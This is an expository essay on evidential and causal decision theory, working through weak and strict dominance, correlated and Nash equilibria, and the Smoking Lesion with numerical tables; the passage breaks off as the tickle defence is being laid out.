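# Evidential decision theory and weakly dominated actions in one-shot games

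## Dominance and how evidential decision theory ranks options

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility given that the agent chooses it. The usual summary is that agents should choose the option whose choice would be the best news. According to its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the option with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probabilities of everything the option does not cause.

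The two theories agree about almost every ordinary decision. They disagree when a choice is evidence about a fact it does not cause. In the Smoking Lesion, a hidden condition inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has either put money in a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of the agent's choice. In cases like these, EDT can favour an option that is worse than another whatever the hidden facts are. Many philosophers have rejected EDT because this looks like a plain mistake.

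Whether the objection succeeds depends on when EDT favours a weakly dominated option. Much of the answer follows from arithmetic, without taking a position on the smoking lesion or Newcomb's problem.

### Options, states and dominance

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the agent's options (the available actions), the states of the world that matter, and a utility for each pair of option and state. A state is a way the world may be that the agent's option does not cause. In a one-shot game, where each player chooses once without seeing the others' choices, those choices are part of the state. The utility u(a, s) is a number that measures how good the agent finds the outcome of option a in state s.

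Suppose an agent may pick one of three lottery tickets. A coin has already been tossed, the agent does not know how it landed, and the tickets pay as follows:

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 3 |
| Green | 0 | 2 |
| Red | −1 | 1 |

One option strictly dominates another when it is better in every state. Blue strictly dominates Red because it pays more whichever way the coin landed. An option weakly dominates another when it is worse in no state and better in at least one. Blue weakly dominates Green because the two pay the same on heads and Blue pays more on tails. Strict dominance is a special case of weak dominance, so an option is called "only weakly dominated" if, like Green, it ties in some state with the rival that dominates it. The comparison must be with the same rival in every state. If an option loses to one rival on heads and to a different one on tails, but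 beats each in the other state, neither rival dominates it, and it may be a sensible hedge.

Dominance arguments need no probabilities, which makes them attractive but also easy to misuse. An agent who has no idea whether the coin was fair can still see that Blue is at least as good as Green.

### The student who need not study

Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student wondering whether to study for an exam. She will either pass or fail. If she is going to pass, she may as well have fun in the meantime, and the same holds if she is going to fail. With Schwarz's utilities, her table looks like this:

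| | Will pass | Will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying has the higher payoff whether the student passes or fails, but studying affects whether she passes. In Schwarz's example, she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

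Her columns are logically independent of her options, in the sense that all four combinations are possible, but logical independence is too weak a requirement. One repair is to define the states by how the exam would go under each option. If we rule out the case where she would pass only if she didn't study, three states remain: she would pass either way (probability 0.2), she would pass only if she studied (0.7), or she would fail either way (0.1).

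| | Pass either way | Pass only if she studies | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Studying doesn't affect which of these columns is the true one. Not studying no longer dominates, because studying is better by 3 in the middle column. The expected utilities are still 0.1 and −0.6.

So a dominance argument is sound only when the states are independent of the options, but "independent" can mean two things. A state s is *probabilistically* independent of the choice between a and b when the agent would give s the same probability on learning that it will do a as on learning that it will do b. A state is *causally* independent of that choice when doing a instead of b has no influence on whether the state obtains. The states in the student's first table are independent in neither sense, which is why nobody defends her reasoning. A falling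 barometer makes a storm more probable without causing it, because a drop in air pressure is the common cause of both. A choice can likewise make a state more probable without influencing whether it obtains.

As Schwarz explains, requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, while requiring causal independence leads to CDT. Each camp accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

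Game theory usually assumes that when players move without seeing one another, their moves neither influence one another nor provide evidence about one another. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, keep the causal assumption and drop the probabilistic one, so a player's own choice may be evidence about another's. Spohn conceded in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) that this looks like causal nonsense at first, because Ann's choice would seem to depend on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's. He defends the idea with Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation of this sort may point to a common cause. Ann and Bob need only believe that something earlier shaped both of their decisions, not that there is a causal loop between them.

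### Two ways of weighting outcomes

Write P(s | a) for the probability of state s given that the agent chooses a. EDT gives option a the value

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(a, s),

where the sum runs over all states. For states that the option does not cause, CDT gives it the value

U(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s).

CDT and EDT differ only in how they weight the utilities. CDT uses the same weights for every option, whereas EDT uses a separate set for each.

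The CDT formula is a special case of an older one. As Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper weighted outcomes by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, s would obtain." They defined s as causally independent of the choice between a and b when this conditional holds for a if and only if it holds for b. If s is causally independent of the choice among all the options, the conditional is true exactly when s is true, because the agent will take one of those options. The weight is then P(s). The student's passing is not causally independent of whether she studies, so CDT uses the probabilities of what would happen if she studied and if she did not. Both CDT and EDT recommend that she study.

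EDT and CDT disagree about the tickets if a friend saw the coin land and steers the agent, with hints too faint to notice, towards Green after tails and towards Blue after heads. The agent gives tails a probability of 0.8 if it picks Green and 0.2 if it picks Blue. It expects to pick each of these with probability 0.5 and never to pick Red, so tails has an overall probability of 0.5. EDT values Green at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and Blue at 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. CDT values Green at 0.5 × 2 = 1 and Blue at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. EDT favours Green, although Blue weakly dominates it and nobody can now change how the coin landed.

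Schwarz lists some considerations in favour of accepting EDT despite this. One is that conditional probability is a much clearer notion than causation, which some philosophers would like to keep out of the theory of choice altogether. Another is that EDT fits Richard Jeffrey's account of utility, on which the utility of a proposition is the average of the utilities of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. On that account, V(a) is the utility of the proposition that the agent does a. Under EDT, agents should therefore choose the act they find most desirable, whereas defenders of CDT have to say that a rational agent sometimes chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one.

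The EDT formula also has the practical benefit of giving the same value however one divides up the states, provided that each pairing of option and state settles everything the agent cares about. For example, the student's two tables both yield 0.1 and −0.6. Causal decision theorists reply, as Schwarz reports, that rational choice aims at bringing about good outcomes, which is different from receiving good news.

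### When EDT respects dominance

Suppose that b weakly dominates a, and that P(s | a) = P(s | b) for every state s. Call the shared value p(s). Subtracting one option's value from the other's gives

V(b) − V(a) = Σ p(s) [u(b, s) − u(a, s)].

The probabilities are all nonnegative, and so are the differences in the brackets, because b weakly dominates a. The sum is therefore at least zero, so EDT never prefers a. If the two options differ in some state with positive probability, that state adds a positive amount to the sum, and EDT strictly prefers b.

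Strict dominance always meets this last condition, because the options differ in every state and some state must have positive probability. Weak dominance may fail to meet it. For example, Blue and Green differ only on tails, so an agent who is certain of heads finds the two tickets equally good. CDT is also indifferent in that case.

The proof requires only that the probabilities be the same for the two options being compared, not complete independence. A third option may be correlated with anything. For example, an agent could regard picking Red as strong evidence of heads and still rank Blue above Green.

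The same proof works for CDT with P(s) in place of p(s), and it needs no assumption about what the choice is evidence for. This is why CDT is known as the theory that respects dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, however, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle, the main premise of the standard argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They still defend taking both boxes, but from a different principle that ties rational choice to guidance and to actual value.

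### The dominance gain and the news term

Now drop the assumption that the probabilities match. The difference in value is

V(b) − V(a) = Σ P(s | b) u(b, s) − Σ P(s | a) u(a, s).

Subtract and add Σ P(s | b) u(a, s), the value that a would have if it came with b's probabilities. Regrouping the terms gives

V(b) − V(a) = Σ P(s | b) [u(b, s) − u(a, s)] − Σ [P(s | a) − P(s | b)] u(a, s).

The first sum is the *dominance gain*, the expected advantage of b over a, calculated state by state. It cannot be negative when b dominates a. The second sum is the *news term*, the part of a's value that comes from making good states more probable without causing them. EDT strictly prefers the dominated option if and only if the news term is larger than the dominance gain.

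With two states the news term becomes a simple product. Let g be the state that is better for someone who takes a, and h the worse one. Since the probabilities of g and h add up to one,

news term = [P(g | a) − P(g | b)] × [u(a, g) − u(a, h)].

The first factor is the strength of the evidence and the second is the payoff at stake. For Green against Blue, with the friend's hints, the news term is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The dominance gain is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, because Blue's only advantage is one extra unit on tails, which has probability 0.2 given Blue. Green is therefore ahead by 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, which agrees with the values of 1.6 and 0.6 above.

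The split between the two parts is partly a matter of convention. One could just as well weight the gain by P(s | a) and multiply the shift in probabilities by u(b, s). For the tickets, this would give a gain of 0.8 and a news term of 1.8, and the difference would still be 1. The two splits agree whenever b's advantage is the same in every state.

More seriously, calling the second sum "news" can mislead, because the algebra holds for any table, including one whose columns the options influence. In the student's first table, not studying dominates, the dominance gain is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6, and the second sum is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. Those 6.3 units are the benefit of studying, and CDT counts them in full.

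Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, give an example of the same kind. Two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing always brings a small reward r, and being sued always costs a larger amount p, so suing strictly dominates, with a gain of r. But each firm must first discuss its plan with its board, and with probability ε the other firm hears that it is about to be sued and sues too. If a firm expects not to be sued if it holds back, suing raises the probability of being sued from 0 to ε. The second sum is therefore εp, and holding back is better whenever εp is greater than r. An evidential and a causal reasoner would both hold back in that case, because the possible leak makes the other firm's decision partly an effect of the first firm's, and so not a state in the sense used here.

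The probabilities and payoffs alone therefore cannot settle whether EDT and CDT disagree. One also has to know why the probabilities differ.

### How far correlation can go

If a strong enough correlation can lift Green above Blue, one might suspect that some correlation or other could lift any option above any rival. It cannot. There are beliefs on which EDT strictly prefers a to all its rivals if and only if the best outcome of a is better than the worst outcome of each rival:

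max u(a, s) > min u(b, s) for every rival b,

where the maximum and the minimum both range over all states.

V(a) is an average of a's utilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and V(b) cannot fall below the smallest of b's. So if V(a) is greater than V(b), a's best outcome must be better than b's worst. For the converse, suppose a's best outcome is better than every rival's worst, and let the agent believe that choosing a goes with a's best state while choosing any rival goes with that rival's worst state. Then V(a) equals a's best utility and each V(b) equals b's worst, so V(a) is the largest. These beliefs are consistent, because an agent may combine any conditional probabilities with any positive probabilities for its own options. The agent need not be certain, because the inequality is strict and conditional probabilities close enough to one are enough.

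An agent that follows EDT may choose even a strictly dominated option. Red's best outcome is 1, and the worst outcome of both Blue and Green is 0. The agent will choose Red if it thinks tails is nearly certain given Red and heads is nearly certain given Blue or Green.

Game theorists have reached almost the same conclusion in a different way. Halpern and Pass call a strategy "minimax dominated" when another strategy's worst payoff is better than its best. They show that a player can justify any strategy that is not minimax dominated by expecting the best case from playing it and the worst case from switching to anything else. These beliefs are about what the other players *would* do if the player switched, so they are causal or at least counterfactual, but they enter the calculation just as conditional probabilities do.

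Salcedo (2013), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, comes closer to EDT in form, since he gives each player a probability for the others' actions conditional on the player's own. These probabilities can differ between the player's actions, and he notes that this is why even a strictly dominated action can be worth taking. In his example, two prisoners hire a lawyer, who advises each of them to confess if the other has already confessed and to stay silent otherwise. Neither prisoner knows who will be asked first, so confessing has an even chance of causing the other to confess, and silence can be the better choice for both. The dependence between their actions is causal, as it was between the two firms.

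Salcedo proves that an action is optimal under some such beliefs if and only if no rival "absolutely dominates" it, his term for the relation that Halpern and Pass define. Both results allow ties, so an action whose best payoff equals a rival's worst can be among the optimal actions, but EDT can strictly prefer it only if its best payoff exceeds the rival's worst. Salcedo's method of checking also works for EDT. One finds the highest payoff that any rival guarantees and checks whether the action's best payoff exceeds it.

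A similar condition appears in a comment on the *MIRIx Stanford report*, the notes of a May 2015 workshop. The participants had defined an "evidential equilibrium", roughly a joint probability distribution over the players' choices under which each player does best given their own choice, or a limit of such distributions. The commenter proposed that a pair of choices (a, b) qualifies whenever, for each alternative a′, there is some b′ with U(a′, b′) no greater than U(a, b). The reply was that the definition was probably wrong. In any case, an equilibrium is harder to construct than a single agent's preference, because one joint distribution has to suit all the players.

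Assumptions about the other player can narrow the range of beliefs considerably. In another example from Halpern and Pass, two players each announce a whole number from 1 up to some limit. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. If the limit is 3, announcing 1 always yields 1 and any other announcement yields at least 1.5, so evidential decision theory never ranks announcing 1 first, however the player believes the two choices are correlated.

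Announcing 2 is harder to rule out. Against 1, 2 and 3, it yields 1.5, 2 and 2, while announcing 3 yields 1.5, 2.5 and 3. Announcing 3 weakly dominates, but EDT could still favour 2 for an agent who thought that the other player would announce 3 if the agent announced 2, and 1 if the agent announced 3. This belief is odd because no rational player announces 1. An agent who is certain that the other player won't announce 1, whatever the agent itself announces, expects at least 2.5 from announcing 3 and at most 2 from announcing 2. With a higher limit, repeating this reasoning eliminates one number at a time until only the highest is left.

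Even without assumptions about rationality, EDT never strictly prefers some weakly dominated options to the options that dominate them. Let a pay 0 in both of two states, and let b pay 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The best outcome of a and the worst outcome of b are both 0, so EDT cannot strictly prefer a, whatever the agent believes. In the decomposition, the news term for a is zero however strong the correlation, because a pays the same in both states and so neither state is good news for someone who takes it. V(a) is 0, and V(b) is the probability of the second state given b. The two options tie if the agent is certain that choosing b goes with the first state. Otherwise, EDT prefers b.

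## A one-shot game against a stranger

Suppose two strangers each choose C or D once, without seeing the other's choice. If both play C, each gets 2. If only one of them plays C, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. If both play D, neither gets anything. In this constructed game, one of the players, the agent, faces the following table:

| | Stranger plays C | Stranger plays D |
|---|---|---|
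| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 |

D only weakly dominates C, because the two tie if the stranger plays D.

The game closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma, where C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. Both players prefer (C, C) to (D, D), but D weakly dominates C for each of them. C and D tie against someone who defects, whereas in the usual prisoner's dilemma D is strictly better there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls a version that allows certain ties, including this one, a "weak PD".

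The agent knows nothing about the stranger that would make its own choice evidence about the stranger's, so it can treat the stranger's choice as it would any other uncertain fact. Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), holds that one should think about all games this way, since other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world". Let q be the probability that the stranger plays C, whatever the agent does. Then C is worth 2q and D is worth 3q, according to both EDT and CDT.

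D is worth exactly q more than C. If q is 0.5, D is worth 1.5 and C is worth 1. If q is 0.01, D is worth 0.03 and C is worth 0.02. The two are equal only when q is zero, so C is never better than D.

Such a tie is impossible when one action strictly dominates the other. In the standard prisoner's dilemma in Apt's *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011), mutual defection gives each player 1 and the other payoffs are the same as here. The expected payoff of D is then 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is 1 more than that of C for every q.

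These calculations use the same q for both options. *Two Notions of Best Response* calls this condition "subjective independence" and notes that whatever is best by causal standards is then also best by evidential standards. (If the other player were a copy certain to match the agent's choice, EDT would compare 2 with 0 and pick C.)

Two players' choices can be independent in each of two situations but correlated when the situations are mixed. In an example from *Two Notions of Best Response*, a wizard curses a player with probability 0.8 on even-numbered turns and 0.5 on odd-numbered turns. The player can eat an unpleasant toad to weaken the curse. The player nearly always eats the toad on even turns, and does so half the time on odd turns, when the two options are equally good. On each kind of turn, the player's choice is independent of the wizard's. But if we mix the two kinds equally,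 two-thirds of the toad-eating happens on even turns, so the probability of a curse is about 0.7 given that the player eats the toad and 0.5 given that the player doesn't. Eating the toad then has an expected utility of about 0.34, against 0.5 for not eating it, although eating it is at least as good on either kind of turn. Independence in the game against the stranger therefore requires both that the players have no contact and that the agent is certain about any feature of the situation that affects both choices.

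### Nash equilibrium and ties

Nash equilibrium, the most common solution concept in game theory, allows for a belief that q is exactly zero. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by switching alone. Suppose the agent plays C and the stranger plays D. The agent gets 0 and would still get 0 by switching to D. The stranger gets 3 and would get only 2 by switching to C. So (C, D) is a Nash equilibrium, even though the agent's option is weakly dominated.

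By symmetry, (D, C) is another equilibrium, and (D, D) is a third. The constructed game is a counterexample to the claim, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma, that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a weak PD. If players may randomise, the equilibria are all the combinations in which at least one player is certain to play D.

In a Nash equilibrium, no alternative does better than the action played, so a weakly dominated action can be played only if it does exactly as well as the action that dominates it. As with the Blue and Green tickets, this requires every state in which the two actions' payoffs differ to have probability zero. In (C, D), that state is the one in which the stranger plays C.

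A Nash equilibrium can consist entirely of weakly dominated actions. Apt takes Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, and lets each player also stand the coin on its edge. If either player does this, both get −1, which is as bad as losing. Edge is weakly dominated for each player, but (Edge, Edge) is a Nash equilibrium because when one player chooses Edge, the other gets −1 whatever they choose. It is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

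Apt thinks a rational player clearly won't choose a strictly dominated strategy, but calls the question of whether one would choose a weakly dominated strategy "more subtle" and leaves it open.

### Trembles

Threats give a better reason to exclude weakly dominated options. In an example from lecture notes at KTH (2015), a firm considers entering a market, and the incumbent can fight or yield. If the newcomer stays out, the incumbent gets 3 and the newcomer gets 1. If the newcomer enters, each gets 0 if the incumbent fights and 2 if it yields. In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer stays out because the incumbent would fight. Fighting is weakly dominated by yielding, but planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff as long as the newcomer stays out.

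In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Reinhard Selten addressed this problem by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. Players choose every option with positive probability, but choose each option that is not a best reply with probability at most ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of such strategy combinations as ε goes to zero. In the market game, even a tiny chance of entry makes yielding strictly better for the incumbent, so the only perfect equilibrium has the newcomer enter and the incumbent yield.

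In the constructed game, a tremble makes q positive. D is then strictly better than C for each player, so each plays C with probability at most ε, and only (D, D) remains as ε goes to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has a perfect equilibrium and that none of its perfect equilibria contains a weakly dominated strategy. KTH's notes also report Eric van Damme's result that in two-player games every Nash equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is perfect. In infinite games, a sequence of undominated strategies can approach a dominated one, so *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) also considers the weaker requirement that a strategy be a limit of undominated ones.

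Allowing for trembles can leave both players worse off. In another of KTH's examples, two players each choose A or B. A player who chooses A gets 9 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, while a player who chooses B gets 9 if the other chooses A and 1 otherwise. B weakly dominates A, and the only perfect equilibrium is (B, B), where each player gets 1. (A, A) is also a Nash equilibrium, and there each player gets 9. Whether it is reasonable to give up that outcome because of a one-in-a-million slip depends on why the agent expected the other player to choose A.

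### Giving every state a positive probability

The same result follows without assuming that players make mistakes, provided the agent rules nothing out. If q is positive, however small, D beats C. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) proves more generally that an agent who gives positive probability to every strategy in a pool never selects one that is weakly dominated over that pool. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) explain in *Admissibility in Games* that the converse also holds, so a strategy is admissible, meaning not weakly dominated, if and only if it is optimal under some belief that gives positive probability to every combination of the other players' strategies. For this equivalence, the dominating strategy may be randomised.

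The requirement excludes C only because the agent has the same beliefs about the stranger whichever option it considers. In the lottery with the hinting friend, heads and tails both had positive probability given either ticket, and EDT still preferred the weakly dominated ticket.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* also points out that dominance depends on the agent's goals. Suppose the agent gives weight λ to the sum of both players' payoffs and weight 1 − λ to its own. If the stranger plays C, the agent's C is worth 2 + 2λ and its D is worth 3. If the stranger plays D, C is worth 3λ and D is worth 0. D therefore stops dominating C as soon as λ is positive, and C strictly dominates D once λ exceeds one half. Such an agent may have a good reason, unrelated to correlation, to play C against a stranger.

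More seriously, ruling nothing out seems to conflict with trusting the other player to be rational. Larry Samuelson raised this problem in 1992, and it also arises in the constructed game. If rational players rule nothing out, a rational stranger plays D. An agent who is certain that the stranger is rational must then set q to zero, and so rules something out.

Brandenburger and colleagues resolve the conflict with a ranked list of beliefs, in which each belief matters only if all the earlier ones leave a tie. The agent's first belief could be that the stranger will play D, and its second that the stranger will play C. Under the first belief, C and D are both worth 0. Under the second, D is worth 3 and C is worth 2, so the agent plays D. The agent treats the stranger playing C as infinitely less likely than the stranger playing D, but not as impossible. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991),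 in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, had already characterised perfect equilibrium with such beliefs, so one can keep Selten's conclusion without assuming that players make mistakes.

### Deleting weakly dominated options

Another approach is to delete weakly dominated options, then delete any that have become weakly dominated in the smaller game, and so on. Deleting C for both players at once leaves (D, D).

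But if we delete only the agent's C first, the stranger faces a certain D and gets 0 from either option. The stranger's C is then no longer dominated, so the process stops. If we delete only the stranger's C first, the agent keeps both options instead. The constructed game therefore has three possible results, depending on the order of deletion.

The order can even reverse the advice to a player. In the following game from Apt, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's:

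| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Left weakly dominates both Middle and Right. If we delete Right first, Up weakly dominates Down, and the process can end at (Up, Left). If we delete Middle first, Down weakly dominates Up, and it can end at (Down, Left). If we delete Middle and Right together, Up and Down tie. These differences are not evidence about how the column player is likely to choose.

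Strict dominance doesn't have this problem, since every order of deletion gives the same result in a finite game. The difference matters in practice because, as *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes, people often delete dominated strategies to shrink a game before computing its equilibria. Deleting weakly dominated strategies can also remove equilibria. In Apt's version of Matching Pennies, doing so removes Edge and leaves a game that has no equilibrium without randomising.

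One could settle the order of deletion by removing every player's weakly dominated options at once in each round. Brandenburger and colleagues justify this procedure in terms of players' beliefs. If the model includes a rich enough range of possible beliefs, the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of deletion are those that players can choose when they are rational, assume that the others are rational, and so on up to m levels. Brandenburger and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, no such model allows the assumption to hold at every level. Spohn accepts repeated deletion for a prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times, where the objections about order don't apply. The procedure recommends defecting every time, which he finds so disconcerting that he takes it to refute the underlying theory of rationality.

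### Correlation without evidence

The analysis so far assumed that the two choices are independent. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, allows them to be correlated. For example, a chance device might pick a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know, and show each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by playing the action they are shown, provided the other player does too.

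One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken. If both players give way, each gets 6. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. The device chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player gives way. A player who hears "give way" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either suggestion, and so expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. A player who hears "don't give way" knows that the other will, and gets 7 rather than 6 by obeying. Each player expects 5 overall, and their actions are correlated.

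Correlation of this kind cannot support a strictly dominated action. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If a coin toss decided which player defected, each would average 3, but the player assigned to cooperate could get 1 instead of 0 by also defecting.

The same coin toss works in the constructed game. A player who hears "play C" knows that the other will play D and gets 0 from either C or D, so obeying is permissible. Each player averages 1.5.

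To state the condition generally, write p(a, s) for the probability that the device suggests a to the agent and s to the other player. For every suggestion a and every alternative b, a correlated equilibrium requires

Σ p(a, s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0.

If b strictly dominates a, every bracket is negative, so the device can never suggest a. If b only weakly dominates a, the device can suggest a only in states where the two tie. For C and D in the constructed game, the left-hand side is −p(C, C), so the condition is that the device never suggests C to both players. The remaining conditions always hold.

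A correlation between the players' choices makes little difference here. Aumann argues that when a player's own choice seems to help them guess what others will do, the player is "not really conditioning on his choice" but on the information that led to it. Someone who hears "play C" learns something about the other player from the suggestion. They learn nothing more by obeying or disobeying it, so the same probabilities apply to both options, and EDT agrees with CDT.

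Aumann proves that if players have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given their information, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. *An extension of Aumann's approach for reducing game theory* interprets this as a result about players who all follow CDT, because the definition of rationality compares a player's payoff with what they would have received by acting differently while the others' actions stayed the same. Dropping the common prior allows many more outcomes, but a strictly dominated action remains irrational, because no single belief about the others can make it optimal.

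Spohn observes that players in a correlated equilibrium still ask whether they could do better by independently choosing another option, whereas his dependency equilibria evaluate each option using probabilities conditional on that option. If a player has the same beliefs about the stranger whichever option they choose, C can at best tie with D, so neither EDT nor CDT prefers C.

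## The Smoking Lesion

A player's choice may be evidence about the player's own body, though it is no evidence about a stranger. The Smoking Lesion is the best-known example. Smoking is harmless in this case, so someone who enjoys it seems to have every reason to smoke, but doing so would be evidence that they have a lesion that causes cancer.

### Fisher's hypothesis

The smoking lesion story began as a serious proposal about real smokers. In the 1950s, the Medical Research Council's statisticians reported a strong association between cigarettes and lung cancer. R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, objected in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957) that two other explanations were still possible. The early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke, or smoking and cancer might have a common cause, which Fisher suggested could be the smoker's genes.

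Fisher looked for evidence in twins. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that smoking habits differed distinctly in 24% of identical twin pairs and about half of non-identical pairs. A critic suggested that identical twins copy each other. Fisher replied in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on 53 more identical pairs. Habits differed in 4 of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth and in 5 of the 26 pairs raised together, so copying could hardly explain the resemblance.

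These data are some evidence that genes influence smoking, but Fisher's hypothesis also required the same genes to cause cancer, strongly enough to account for the association. In fact, smoking causes lung cancer. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) suggests that Fisher's conservative politics may partly explain his mistake.

Tobacco companies promoted the common-cause explanation too. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out, the companies must have assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. EDT seems to imply that those people should have stopped anyway.

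### From medicine to decision theory

Philosophers became interested in such cases after Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the causal response to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Gibbard and Harper developed Stalnaker's idea in print in 1978, Brian Skyrms published his own version in 1980, and Lewis published his in 1981. Newcomb's predictor is hypothetical, but diseases with behavioural symptoms are common, so "medical Newcomb problems" offered a more realistic way to contrast EDT with CDT.

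Later writers often repeat the wording of the case in Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005). Susan knows that smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a certain condition tends to cause both. Among people with the condition, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Egan thinks it is clear that she should smoke, and counts EDT's advice to abstain as a reason to reject the theory.

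To put numbers on the case, suppose that smoking is worth 10 to Susan and cancer costs her 100. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Her payoffs are then as follows:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Smoking strictly dominates abstaining, because it is better by 10 in both columns. But suppose Susan gives the lesion a probability of 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she abstains. Then

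V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = −70,

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20.

The dominance gain from smoking is 10. The news term for abstaining is 0.6 × 100 = 60, because the lesion would lower her payoff by 100 and her probability of being free of it is 0.6 higher if she abstains. EDT therefore seems to favour abstaining by 50. For CDT, if the lesion has probability p, smoking is worth 10 − 100p and abstaining −100p, so smoking is better by 10 for every p.

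EDT would recommend abstaining even if the correlation were much weaker. Abstaining has the higher evidential value whenever smoking raises the probability of the lesion by more than 0.1, the ratio of the pleasure's utility to the disutility of cancer. With the current correlation, EDT would recommend smoking only if the pleasure had a utility above 60.

EDT would give the same values if smoking caused cancer and the probabilities of cancer were 0.8 and 0.2. Critics find this hard to accept because Susan can't lower her risk of cancer by abstaining. She would only avoid evidence about her risk, while giving up something she enjoys.

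### A lesion that spoils the pleasure

Abstaining becomes only weakly dominated if the lesion makes people crave cigarettes without enjoying them, so that only people without the lesion get the 10 units of pleasure.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −100 | 10 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

With the same probabilities, smoking is now worth 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 10 = −78, and abstaining is still worth −20. The news term remains 60, but the dominance gain falls to 2, because Susan benefits from smoking only if she lacks the lesion, and the probability of that is 0.2 if she smokes.

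EDT therefore favours abstaining on even weaker evidence. If the probability of the lesion given smoking is still 0.8, EDT favours abstaining in the original case when the probability of the lesion given abstaining is below 0.7, and in the new case when it is below 0.78.

The change also lets Susan find out whether she has the lesion. If she has ever enjoyed a cigarette, she doesn't have it, and she should smoke according to both theories. The puzzle arises only if she has never tried smoking or can't tell enjoyment from the relief of a craving.

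### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have mostly replied that the theory does not tell Susan to abstain. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells argued that a common cause of this kind would have to influence the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent can take into account before choosing. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", after the tickle of desire that would reveal the lesion.

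Fisher's account of smokers fits the argument well. He thought their "personal temperaments and dispositions" might partly explain why they took up their habits, and people usually know something about their temperaments before they decide whether to smoke.

In a hypothetical group of 800 people, half crave cigarettes. The lesion influences smoking only by causing this craving, which makes people more likely to smoke.

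| | Smokers | Smokers with lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 350 | 315 | 50 | 45 |
| No craving | 50 | 5 | 350 | 35 |
| Everyone | 400 | 320 | 400 | 80 |

The bottom row gives Susan's original probabilities, in which 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers have the lesion. But whether or not they smoke, 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, and 10% of people without the craving do. The craving *screens off* smoking from the lesion, meaning that smoking and the lesion are no longer correlated once one knows whether the person has the craving.

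If Susan notices a craving, she should give the lesion a probability of 0.9 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth −80 and abstaining −90. If she notices no craving but would still enjoy a cigarette, smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −10. Either way, EDT agrees with CDT that she should smoke. The two theories also agree in the version where the lesion spoils the pleasure of smoking, although for someone with a craving, smoking is worth only 1 more than abstaining (−89 compared with −90).

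The argument has four steps:

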